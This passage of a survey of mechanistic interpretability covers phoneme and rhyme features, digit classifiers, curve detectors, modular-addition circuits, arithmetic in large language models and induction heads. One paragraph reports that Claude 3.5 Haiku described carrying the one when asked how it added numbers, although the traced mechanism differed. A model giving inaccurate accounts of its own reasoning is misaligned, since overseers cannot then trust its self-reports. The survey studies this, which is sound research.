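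They intervened on features for laughter, the speaker's gender and the speed of speech, but did not test whether the model uses the phoneme features. Raising one feature increased the probability of laughter from 0.02 to 0.79, according to an external measure. Raising or lowering another changed the average length of the spoken part from about 4 seconds to 2.8 or 10.6, with the same words. These strong effects show that the model uses whatever those features represent. An equivalent test for /k/ would be to raise its feature just as the model is about to say "tea" and check whether it says "key" instead.

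An experiment like that needs a comparison with random directions, because any large enough push will change the sound somehow. *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* (2026) includes one in its design, steering 55 concepts with SAE features and with random directions. Timing would also be difficult, because each speech code in CosyVoice3 covers 40 milliseconds. That is longer than the voicing delay after the p in "spit", so the codes are too coarse to locate the delay precisely.

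### Rhyming without hearing

Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, can rhyme even though it has never processed a recording. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* investigates how. A language model splits text into tokens, many of which are whole words, and starts with a fixed list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. This model's embeddings have 2,048 numbers each. The researchers trained a linear probe to read from a word's embedding which of 44 English phonemes the word contains, using a pronunciation dictionary for the correct answers. The probe was correct for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% for the same kind of probe on random embeddings, which shows that the model's embeddings contain phonetic information.

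The probe has a set of weights for each phoneme, which the researchers treated as that phoneme's vector. To test whether the model uses these vectors, they asked it for words that rhyme with "leet" and changed the embedding of "leet":

new embedding = old embedding + *c* × (vector for the vowel of "bed" − vector for the vowel of "beat")

As they increased *c*, the model moved from words with the vowel of "beat" to words with the vowel of "bed". So the vectors affect rhyming, which is evidence that the model uses them. But when they tried to move "store" towards the vowel of "bed", small values of *c* produced words with a third vowel, that of "beat".

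Next, they looked for the components that use this information by copying activations between runs, as in the example with Rome and Paris. They asked the model for rhymes with "clean" in one run and "track" in another, and its first choices were "keen" and "back". On a scale where 1 is the full difference between the two answers, copying the activations of a single attention head in layer 12 had an effect of 0.48. The next most important component scored 0.19, and the average was 0.002.

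At the end of the prompt, this head attends to the word to be rhymed. Its output favours tokens that sound similar, even in other languages. For "plush", these include an Arabic token with a "sh" sound. The researchers call it a "phoneme mover head" because it seems to carry the word's sounds to the position where the model answers. They checked 100 runs by hand and found suitable sounds in the head's output every time the model found a rhyme, but also in 25 runs where the model failed, so later steps matter too.

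The model doesn't depend on this head alone. Two heads in layer 14 attend to the same places, and leaving any one of the three on was enough for normal rhyming. With all three off, the model stopped producing rhymes as single tokens and built its answers from pieces, such as "l" followed by "ush". Some of these rhymed. The model may have relied on spelling instead, since English words with similar spellings often rhyme.

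The embedding encodes the sounds of the word, and a few attention heads move this information to the end of the prompt. Nobody has yet explained how the model then chooses a word with the same ending and a different beginning.

The study also compares the model's vowels with the chart that phoneticians use, which arranges vowels by how far forward and how high the tongue is. The researchers plotted the phoneme vectors along the directions in which the head's output varies most. Vowels made at the front of the mouth were mostly at one end and those made at the back at the other, with each group roughly in order of how open the mouth is. A few vowels were out of place, including the one in "bit", and the researchers suspect this is because English often combines them with other vowels in diphthongs.

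The resemblance is interesting because the model has no mouth, so the similarity must have come from indirect evidence in text, such as rhymes, misspellings and puns. But the researchers drew the model's chart by hand to fit the pattern they saw. With so few vowels and some freedom in choosing the axes, a partial match isn't very surprising. They could test whether the match is better than chance by comparing its score with those of many random rearrangements of the same vowels.

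### Sound or spelling?

English words that rhyme often end in the same letters, so a vector for the vowel of "beat" could partly represent the letters "ea". Chinese characters give fewer clues to their pronunciation, and *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes can read information about the characters' pronunciation from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B.

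Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, separated sound from spelling by studying the choice between "a" and "an" in English. The choice depends on the next sound, so people write "an hour" and "a university". Kim and Lee trained a classifier on the embeddings of words whose first letter gives the right answer, such as "apple" and "banana", then tested it on the exceptions. It was right on 41 of 41 in a Llama model, 39 of 41 in a Qwen model and 49 of 50 in a Gemma model. When they removed the direction the classifier found, a second classifier did no better than chance in cross-validation, so the information seems to lie along a single direction.

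To test whether the models use this direction, Kim and Lee invented 500 words that exist only as embeddings. They varied each embedding only along the direction, then had the model translate a Chinese sentence containing the invented word into English. As they moved the word from the typical value for consonants to the typical value for vowels, the model went from favoring "a" to favoring "an". The model has to choose the article before it writes the noun. Kim and Lee report that it predicts the noun internally and bases the article on the noun's position along the direction, which is a fuller account of a mechanism than any of the speech studies give.

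It is less certain that the direction represents sound. Kim and Lee labelled words by how they are used with "a" and "an" in Wikipedia, where "hour" follows "an". A model could learn a property that means only "takes *an*", and a direction for that property would pass both the test on exceptions and the test with invented words. Kim and Lee found similar effects for sound-dependent word forms in Korean, Turkish, Italian and French, but the effect didn't extend in the same way to direct questions about how words sound. We would expect this if the direction mainly represented grammar. There is better evidence that the vowel vectors in the rhyming study represent sound, because the labels came from a pronunciation dictionary and the vectors were tested on a different task. A similar test for "a" and "an" would be to push a word along the direction and see whether the model then chooses different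 words to alliterate with it.

### Where the phoneme labels stop helping

With phoneme labels, these researchers could use dictionaries, alignment programs and decades of listening experiments. More general labels can miss details that phoneme labels capture. For example, Aparin and colleagues also had an automatic captioning system describe the sounds that activate each of their features, and its description for a feature that responds to "ba" was "a man is speaking".

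Phoneme labels can also make two networks look more alike than they are. By the generous scoring above, the last layers of Whisper and HuBERT have features for almost the same share of phonemes in speech. But when Aparin and colleagues matched the features directly, at most 180 of the 6,144 features in any HuBERT layer (about 3%) had a counterpart in Whisper. Two features can both be labeled /s/ but be active on largely different examples of it. The randomness of SAE training explains some of the mismatch, but two SAEs trained on HuBERT's last layer still had about half of their features in common.

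Other features fit the labels only in part. Aparin and colleagues compared some of them with electrical activity in the brains of 19 people listening to audiobooks, and about 1% tracked this activity. Many of these responded to only some occurrences of a particular vowel. A phonetician could look for a pattern in them, such as stress or a neighbouring consonant. If there is none, there is no phonetic term for what the feature represents. HuBERT also has features that mark where speech begins and ends, which are easy to recognise by ear but don't belong to any phoneme.

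The biggest gap in the evidence is whether speech models use the phoneme features they contain. None of these studies changed a phoneme feature inside a speech recogniser and checked whether the recogniser then wrote "pit" instead of "bit". The successful interventions on speech models instead changed whether Whisper detected speech at all, or how a synthetic voice laughed and how fast it spoke.

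## Simple images and simple visual stimuli

Research on vision has gone further than research on speech in one respect, because vision researchers have read parts of a network's mechanism directly from its weights. They did this in small networks trained on handwritten digits and in a large network that was trained on photographs and tested with computer-drawn curves.

### Why a hidden layer makes digits hard to read

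MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits that researchers have used for decades to test new methods. The simplest network for classifying them has no hidden layer. It computes a score for each of the ten digits as a weighted sum of the image's 784 pixels, then picks the digit with the highest score. A researcher can display the weights for "0" as a picture, with light areas where ink raises the score and dark areas where ink lowers it. We would expect a light ring with a dark centre, because a 0 has no ink in the middle. This picture fully explains the score for "0", because each pixel's effect on the score doesn't depend on the other pixels.

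That stops being true once the network has a hidden layer. In a layer of 64 ReLU units, each unit's weights still make a picture, but a small change to one pixel affects the scores through a unit only when that unit is active, which also depends on the other pixels. For any fixed combination of active units, the network is again equivalent to ten pictures. But 64 units have about 18 billion billion possible combinations, too many to check one by one. ARC had the same problem with the wedges in AlgZoo.

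Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes, describes such hidden units as "inscrutable". The researchers knew of no mechanistic account of how even very simple networks of this kind classify digits.

### Templates or clusters?

The Anthropic team had started with digits because it expected them to be easier than language. It used dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, to try to extract features from networks with one to three layers of 16 to 64 units. Many of the features were easy to interpret. Each of these corresponded to a single digit, and one digit often had several features for slightly different ways of drawing it. A feature for a digit also raised the probability of that digit in the output. The team took this as a sign that the networks compare each image with a set of templates.

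Templates would work well with superposition because few need to be active at once, since each image shows one digit drawn in one way. The team also considered that the networks might use parts of digits, such as lines and loops, but found no such features.

The researchers couldn't tell whether they had found features that the networks use or just groups of similar images. If a network has a definite number of features, the reconstruction error should fall quickly until the dictionary has that many entries, and slowly after that. They looked for this bend in the error curve and didn't find it. An accurate reconstruction needed either many active features per image or a dictionary about as large as the data set, which would explain little more than a list of the images.

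Anthropic's team considered the features' effect on the output its best evidence that they were real. But simple clusters could have the same effect. The scores are weighted sums of the last layer's activations, so if we average those activations over any group of 7s that the network classifies correctly, the average will also favour "7", whether or not the network has a feature for that group.

The team gave up on digits and went straight to language models. It noted that researchers had explained parts of more sophisticated networks, including a one-layer language model, but had made little progress on ordinary hidden layers in small networks. Superposition might be the reason. The team also suggested that small networks might lack "crisp abstractions", in which case shrinking the domain and the network could make interpretation harder.

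### Multiplying instead of switching

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, made more progress by changing the network. Each hidden unit in their bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them together. It has no ReLU, so nothing switches on or off, and each digit's score is a sum of products of pairs of inputs. Linear algebra can rewrite that score exactly as

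score = λ₁(*v*₁ · *x*)² + λ₂(*v*₂ · *x*)² + …

Here *x* is the image and each eigenvector *v* is a pattern of weights that a researcher can display as a picture. The product *v* · *x* measures how well the image matches the pattern. Each eigenvalue λ sets how much a match counts towards the digit, or against it if λ is negative.

For example, suppose a unit multiplies the brightness of two pixels, *a* and *b*. We can rewrite the product as

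*ab* = ¼(*a* + *b*)² − ¼(*a* − *b*)²

The first pattern adds the two pixels and raises the digit's score, while the second takes their difference and lowers the score. If both pixels are 1, the score is 1 − 0 = 1. If only one is 1, the score is ¼ − ¼ = 0.

Squaring also gives an image and its exact negative the same effect. An image gets a strong response if it matches either the positive or the negative areas of a pattern, but if it matches both, the two contributions cancel.

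In the network that Pearce and colleagues display, each digit has 512 patterns, but only a small fraction have much influence. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive patterns respond to the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom part. The negative patterns are harder to interpret. One responds to an upward curve in the top right, where a 5 should have a horizontal stroke. Keeping only a handful of patterns per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%.

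The patterns were also stable across training runs, unlike the solutions that many small networks learn. The strongest patterns from different runs had a similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 (where 1 means identical), and the similarity was higher for larger networks.

The rapid fall in the eigenvalues resembles the cutoff that Anthropic's team had looked for without success. But the method also imposes some structure, because it requires the patterns for a digit to be perpendicular to one another. If a network gave equal weight to two overlapping strokes, one slightly higher than the other, the method would return their sum and difference instead of the two strokes. The two top-stroke patterns for the digit 5 might be an example. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, reports signs that the positive and negative parts of one pattern can hold different orientations of a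 digit, and suggests applying SAEs next. The decomposition describes the arithmetic exactly, but its patterns may not be the most natural way to divide it.

Training also affects how readable the patterns are. Without precautions against overfitting, the patterns concentrated on a few outlying pixels, but they looked more like digits when Pearce and colleagues added random noise to the training images. The researchers could therefore see overfitting in the weights without running the network on any images. They also used the patterns to construct images that the network misclassifies, which is evidence that the patterns affect its decisions.

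Pearce and colleagues tested their method on one of Stephen Casper's puzzles, which has a known answer. The rule labels an image "True" if it is very similar to one particular picture of a 1, or to that picture with light and dark reversed. They trained a bilinear network on this task and found a single dominant pattern, which computes the required similarity. They needed only the network's weights, whereas earlier solvers had needed several methods, the original data and a hint. But the task suits their method unusually well, because the rule treats a picture and its negative alike, and squaring a similarity score does the same.

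Pearce's team could not apply the method to Casper's own network, which has a different design. The method also does not explain the ReLU networks that Anthropic's team gave up on. Researchers can now explain well how one kind of small network classifies digits, partly because they chose a kind that is easier to analyse.

Using bilinear layers may not reduce performance much. According to Pearce and colleagues, they do almost as well in language models as the layers used in leading models at the time. *Weight-based Decomposition* reports that further training can convert an existing language model to bilinear layers, and that the converted model performs about as well as expected of one that had them from the start. In a small language model, Pearce's team also found a circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not". To find it, they relied on features from sparse dictionary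 learning, whereas the analysis of a digit classifier can start from its ten labelled outputs.

### Drawn curves and a photograph classifier

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014 and trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It is small and old by current standards, and the main work on its curve detectors dates from 2020 and 2021. That work is still worth knowing because few researchers have tested a claim about a handful of units so thoroughly.

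In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in one layer. They claimed that each unit detects curves facing in a particular direction and that together the units cover all directions. To test this, they rotated photographs that activated one of the units and plotted its activation against the angle, which neuroscientists call a tuning curve. Each unit had a preferred angle, and as its activation fell, the next unit's activation rose.

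Photographs aren't labelled with the angle and radius of their curves, so the researchers also drew curves themselves and varied both properties in small steps. Some of these plain drawings raised a unit's activation 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The colour of a curve, and whether the shape was filled in, had little effect on the activation.

A unit might respond to any shape with the right tilt, so the researchers also drew pairs of straight lines meeting at an angle. The units responded most when the angle looked most like their preferred curve, and the response grew as the corner became rounder, which is good evidence that the roundness itself matters.

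The drawings also showed that a barely visible change in angle or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations. This weakness would have been hard to discover from photographs, because two photographs almost never differ in just one small respect.

The evidence from photographs is less clear. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each one activated a particular unit. The images with the strongest activations reliably showed curves, but such images are rare. The unit was active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly. Images labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total activation, and the rest came from images in other categories.

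Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata had started to see afterimages and could no longer judge faint ones. The researchers also made pictures of what had activated the unit in each image, and many of these showed subtle curves that he had missed. The explanation is plausible, but the pictures don't prove it, because they show what the units in the previous layer respond to. Many of those units respond to lines and curves, so the pictures could contain curves even when the photograph has hardly any.

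### Reading the weights and rebuilding the units

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes how the weights produce this behaviour. The curve detectors get much of their input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. A grid of 25 weights connects an earlier unit to a later one, with one weight for each nearby position in the image. When both units respond to the same angle, the positive weights in the grid form the shape of the curve, so the later unit adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along that shape. Earlier units for the opposite angle have negative weights, so a curve facing the opposite way lowers the later unit's activation.

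The weights for the other angles are roughly rotated copies, so someone who understands one detector understands most of the others. Olah and colleagues point out two gaps in the account. They multiplied together the weights of two successive steps to get a single grid, ignoring a ReLU between them, and they could not explain many of the smaller weights.

To test this account, the researchers built curve detectors by setting every weight by hand. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that these artificial units respond to drawn curves much like the trained ones do, across a range of angles and radii. This is a harder test than naming what a unit responds to, because someone who misunderstands the algorithm is unlikely to build a working copy.

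The copy worked less well inside the classifier. Christiano noted that it recovered only about half of the accuracy lost by removing the trained units. The artificial units don't handle varied colours and textures as well, which matters far more for photographs than for plain drawings. The researchers had understood the main algorithm, but their account looked more complete than it was because the artificial and trained units agreed on simple curves.

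Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve units but spent months. They stress that the basic function of such units is usually clear at a glance, and that they spent the time on the details.

The ten units also don't cover all angles equally. Tests with drawn curves showed two wide gaps and some smaller ones. Cammarata and colleagues thought that other units that respond to curves at two different angles helped fill them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, repeated the test on features found in the same network with SAEs, which were not in use for this purpose in 2020. Several of these features responded to angles that no single unit covered. Researchers had missed these detectors because they had looked at units one at a time, but the network represents some curves through combinations of units.

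Gorton's SAE also split one of the double-curve units, mainly into two features for single curves and one that still responded to both. When Gorton trained SAEs with a stronger penalty for using many features, the double feature weakened and the single ones strengthened. This suggests the double feature was partly an error of the SAE, but it also means the result depends on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton describes the work as a very early report and shows selected examples without measuring how common they are.

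### Bars and gratings, or natural scenes?

Neuroscientists have argued for decades about the same use of simple stimuli. Much of what they know about the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, comes from recording from single neurons while showing an animal bars, spots or gratings (striped patterns). The standard model from this work resembles an artificial ReLU unit whose inputs are the brightness levels at each point of the image. Later versions add steps such as adjusting for the activity of neighbouring neurons.

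Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated in the mid-2000s that as much as 85% of what V1 does was still unexplained. Olshausen, in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, sets out the arithmetic in lecture slides:

1. Researchers had adequately sampled about 40% of the neurons. An electrode tends to pick up the most active ones, so they had probably missed most of those that seldom fire.
2. For the neurons they had sampled, models explained about 30% to 40% of the variation in responses to natural scenes.
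3. Multiplying the two gives 12% to 16% explained, so roughly 85% was not.

The estimate assumes that the standard model explains none of the responses of the missed neurons, which nobody had measured. If those neurons behave like the ones in the sample, the model explains 30% to 40% of their responses too, and the unexplained part falls to between 60% and 70%, which is still most of V1.

The second number is better supported. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005) reports that models predicted about 40% of the explainable variation in V1 responses during natural vision. Explainable variation excludes the random differences between a neuron's responses to repeated showings of the same film, which no model of the stimulus could predict.

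Olshausen and Field blamed part of the shortfall on simple stimuli. In a linear system, the response to a combination of stimuli is the sum of the responses to each, so a researcher can test each stimulus separately and predict the response to any combination. Neurons are not linear, so their responses to bars and spots may not predict their responses to a forest. Researchers can't test every possible image either. Olshausen points out that even a patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 shades of grey has more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions.

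Direct evidence supported this worry. In experiments that Carandini and colleagues describe, researchers fitted a model of each V1 neuron separately to gratings, to rapid sequences of natural images and to simulated natural vision. Each version predicted new responses to its own type of stimulus better than responses to the others. In other experiments, the parts of a natural scene outside the area that normally drives a neuron changed the neuron's responses in ways that would have been hard to predict from earlier work.

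Nicole Rust and Anthony Movshon defended artificial stimuli. The review by Carandini and colleagues, which Rust co-wrote, describes one way to use them, which is to build a model from responses to simple stimuli and use natural scenes only to test it. Olshausen and others wanted to use natural scenes to help discover the model as well. Both sides agreed that a good model must eventually predict responses to natural scenes.

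A good argument for simple stimuli is that they show which property of an image causes a response. In the review's example from the retina, a model built from a flickering spot of light explained 81% of the variation in one cell's response to new flicker. The same model does much worse when the contrast changes, because the cell then becomes less sensitive and responds faster. With a flickering spot, a researcher can change the contrast alone to measure this effect. In a film, contrast, shape and movement all change together, so their effects are hard to separate. But the same example also supports Olshausen, because contrast changes all the time in natural scenes, and an experiment at one fixed contrast would never have revealed the problem.

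Several of these difficulties disappear in an artificial network. A researcher can record every unit, including those that are rarely active, and the same image always produces the same activations. But choosing the stimuli is still a problem. For example, researchers used drawn curves to test a unit in the layer after InceptionV1's ten curve detectors. It looked like a detector for upward-facing curves that also responded to curves at two other angles. Photographs showed that the unit responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, which explained the extra responses.

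Simple stimuli also do little to help researchers find a feature that nobody has thought to draw. For example, InceptionV1 has units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, as when a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. Olah and colleagues had not expected these units and were confused by them at first. Once they had a hypothesis, artificial patterns became useful, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports the units' tuning curves for such patterns. Photographs showed that the units also respond to changes in detail away from object boundaries, so they aren't simply boundary detectors.

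The neuroscientists' test would also work on the curve detectors. A researcher could run the handmade and trained units on the same photographs and measure how much of the variation in the trained units' responses the handmade units predict. Because the responses contain no random noise, a perfect copy would score 100%.

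## Findings from small tasks, checked in large models

Findings from small networks trained on small tasks need to be checked outside the toy setting. The curve detectors did not need this check because they were found in a network trained on photographs. Researchers have looked in large language models for a method of modular addition, a pair of attention heads that continues repeated text, and superposition.

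### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs but got most of the others wrong. It took about 10,000 passes through the data to get nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy grokking.

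The network turns each number into an angle. For a modulus *p* and a whole number *k*, called the frequency, the number *a* becomes the angle 2π*ka*/*p*, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. It combines the angles for *a* and *b* using school identities such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

and then gives each candidate answer *c* the score

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

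A cosine reaches its highest value, 1, when its angle is a whole number of turns. If *p* is prime, this happens only when *c* is the correct answer. For example, if *p* = 7, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, the sum is 8, which wraps around to 1, so the correct answer is 1.

| Candidate answer *c* | Score with *k* = 1 | Score with *k* = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
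| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

The right answer leads by only 0.38 with one frequency but by 1.6 with two, because each frequency favours different wrong answers. The problem is worse with a modulus of 113, where a single frequency would give the runner-up a score of 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

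A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Replacing the scores with this sum cut the network's loss (its measure of error) to about a fifth of its original value. Removing the frequencies of these cosines reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all other frequencies slightly improved performance. During training, the mechanism grew gradually while accuracy on new pairs was still low. Accuracy jumped later, as training removed what the network had memorised.

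### One algorithm or several?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this method the Clock and report that some networks use a different one, the Pizza. A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between *a* and *b*. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line gives the answer. The line is hard to identify when the midpoint is close to the centre. The Pizza score is therefore the Clock score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)|.

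Both 4 + 4 and 3 + 5 equal 1 modulo 7. With *k* = 1, the Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 for both sums, but the Pizza's score is 1 for 4 + 4 and only 0.62 for 3 + 5, because it depends on the difference between the inputs, *a* − *b*. Zhong and colleagues found this dependence in a transformer with constant attention, which cannot adjust how much it attends to each number. After they isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in this transformer's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. The scores of an ordinary transformer depended much less on *a* − *b*. Small changes to the design or the training settings could switch a network from one method to the other.

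In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are separate methods. They grouped hidden units by frequency and plotted each group's pre-ReLU values together. A Clock should produce a circle and a Pizza a filled disc. Both kinds of transformer produced a disc, including a trained "Clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Across hundreds of networks, the two kinds were almost indistinguishable, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock doesn't arise naturally.

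They also trained networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of combined, and these formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. They count the torus as part of the same family because flattening it in the right direction gives the disc, though this is a loose grouping. The work builds on *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. That paper proposes that all these networks approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5 is 14. Two networks could share this general strategy and still carry it out differently.

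A poor choice of description can also make an orderly network look disordered. Earlier papers had concluded that networks learn modular multiplication in a less readable way than addition, because their activations mixed all the frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that researchers had in effect arranged the numbers in the wrong order around the circle. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat. If we number these places from 0 to 5, we can multiply two numbers by adding their places. For 3 × 5, we add places 1 and 5 to get 6, which wraps around to 0, the place of the number 1. This matches ordinary multiplication, since 15 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 1. With the numbers in this order, the network's embeddings contain only a few frequencies, and the network multiplies numbers by adding their places.

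### Shuffling five items

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, asked whether the result for addition holds for a whole family of tasks, each of which combines two elements of a mathematical group. A group is a set of actions, such as rotations or reorderings, that can follow one another and can each be undone. Their main network learned to combine two reorderings of five items into one. There are 120 such reorderings, so the network has 14,400 pairs to learn.

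According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network represents each reordering as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and gives the highest score to the candidate whose reversal would exactly undo the product. Adding angles is the special case in which the matrices are rotations. All their networks seemed to use this method, but the choice of matrices, their number and the order in which the networks learned them varied between training runs. They call this mixed evidence for universality, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. It supports a weak version, in which networks share general principles, but counts against a strong version, in which they share the circuits themselves.

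In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same design on the same task but described a different algorithm, which called even the general method into question. They found units that track simple facts about the answer, such as whether item 5 could be in first place. Together, the facts about all 25 combinations of item and place identify any reordering. They comment that it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident about conclusions even in such a simple setting.

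Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both teams had missed, and it partly reconciles the two accounts. The network contains Chughtai's matrices, but these matrices swap around a small set of vectors, so the network also represents a short list of items. Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by turning it into a proof of accuracy, as Gross and colleagues had done for networks that pick the largest number. For 45% of the networks, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy in about a third of the time needed to check every pair. They got no useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. Chughtai and colleagues had correctly predicted the effects of removing parts of the network, so an explanation can pass that kind of test and still be incomplete.

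### How language models add

Language models learn ordinary addition from text, and their sums don't wrap around. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for circles in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have six to eight billion weights each. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98% right, and the other two got 81% and 77%.

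The models represent a number by its position on a line, which reflects its size, and its positions on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a helix, the shape made by combining a line with a circle. In 36 + 59, 36 is six-tenths of a turn around the circle that repeats every 10, and 59 is nine-tenths. The angles add up to one and a half turns, which ends at the position for 5, the last digit of 95. Larger sums also need the line, because numbers such as 25 and 125 have the same position on every circle.

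To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with a different first number, then replaced the activations for that number with the values the helix formula gives for the original number. This raised the score for the original answer by 7.2. Using the real activations instead raised it by 8.3, and using a polynomial formula of the same size raised it by only 3.1. The helix therefore captures most of the information about the number that the model uses.

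Kantamneni and Tegmark then followed the calculation through GPT-J:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the end of the prompt.
2. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum.
3. Later feed-forward layers turn that helix into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J adds numbers using the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the middle step. They suspect that the model combines sines and cosines using trigonometric identities, and they note that Nanda and colleagues had not isolated this calculation in their small network either. The evidence shows that the model represents both the inputs and the answer as positions on circles, but several methods could produce that answer from those inputs.

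In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) also examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, but their conclusion sounds like the opposite. They found that about 200 hidden units per layer in the middle and later layers of Llama3-8B were enough to do most of the arithmetic. Many of these units respond to simple patterns. For example, one is active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and makes those answers more likely. For 226 − 68, several such units each make 158 slightly more likely. The researchers call this collection of rules of thumb a "bag of heuristics".

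An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important units to at least one pattern, but a unit needed only a 60% overlap to count as a match, and the researchers had chosen the patterns by eye, which they acknowledge as a source of bias. When they disabled the units for one pattern, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on other problems. The model's mistakes don't seem to come from a lack of patterns, since the problems it got wrong fit more patterns on average than the ones it got right. Instead, the units for the problems it got wrong gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

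These two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A unit that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 implements a rule of thumb, and it also detects a position on the circle that repeats every ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important units with formulas based on the helix and kept about 75% of the performance. The accounts disagree about whether the units together perform a rotation or each apply a separate rule of thumb. A researcher could test this as Christiano recommends, by replacing layers 14 to 18 with a handwritten rotation of the helix. If GPT-J still gave the same answers, including the same mistakes, the Clock would be a good description of those layers.

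Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, adds 36 and 59, and found two paths working in parallel. One estimates the approximate size of the sum. The other finds the last digit, using features that respond to particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had worked out the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school, rather than these two paths. The researchers traced the paths in a more readable substitute network that only approximates Haiku, so their account may miss some of the real calculation.

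The circles found in the toy network also appear in several language models, and interventions show that these models use them. Adding last digits is also modular addition, with a modulus of 10. But the periods in language models come from the decimal system, while the small networks used frequencies that varied between training runs. The language models also need the line, which would be useless for sums that wrap around. Haiku's last-digit path looks more like a table of memorized cases than a rotation, and nobody has shown that any large model multiplies sines and cosines as the Clock requires.

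The evidence also covers a narrow range of arithmetic. GPT-J's helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the same size on three other tasks, including dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5, so GPT-J's activations probably contain other information about numbers. Both teams used models that treat a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that processes one digit at a time has to combine the digits, and it may use a different method.

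### Induction heads

The attention heads that let a network continue "Ada" with "Lovelace" were also discovered in a toy model. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Leaving out the feed-forward layers let the researchers multiply the weight matrices together and see which words a head attends to and which it makes more likely.

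The pair needs two layers because the second head uses the first head's output, which marks each word with the word before it. Strictly speaking, only the second head is an induction head, and the one-layer models in the study had none.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) looked for induction heads in models with up to 13 billion weights. These heads attend to whatever followed the current token last time and make it more likely to come next. The test inputs came from a simple domain, random tokens repeated in the same order. Random tokens have no grammar or meaning, so a head that behaves this way on them must be using the repetition. Heads in the large models did so. Some of them also did more on ordinary text, such as matching words in a sentence with their translations, which the random tokens could not have revealed.

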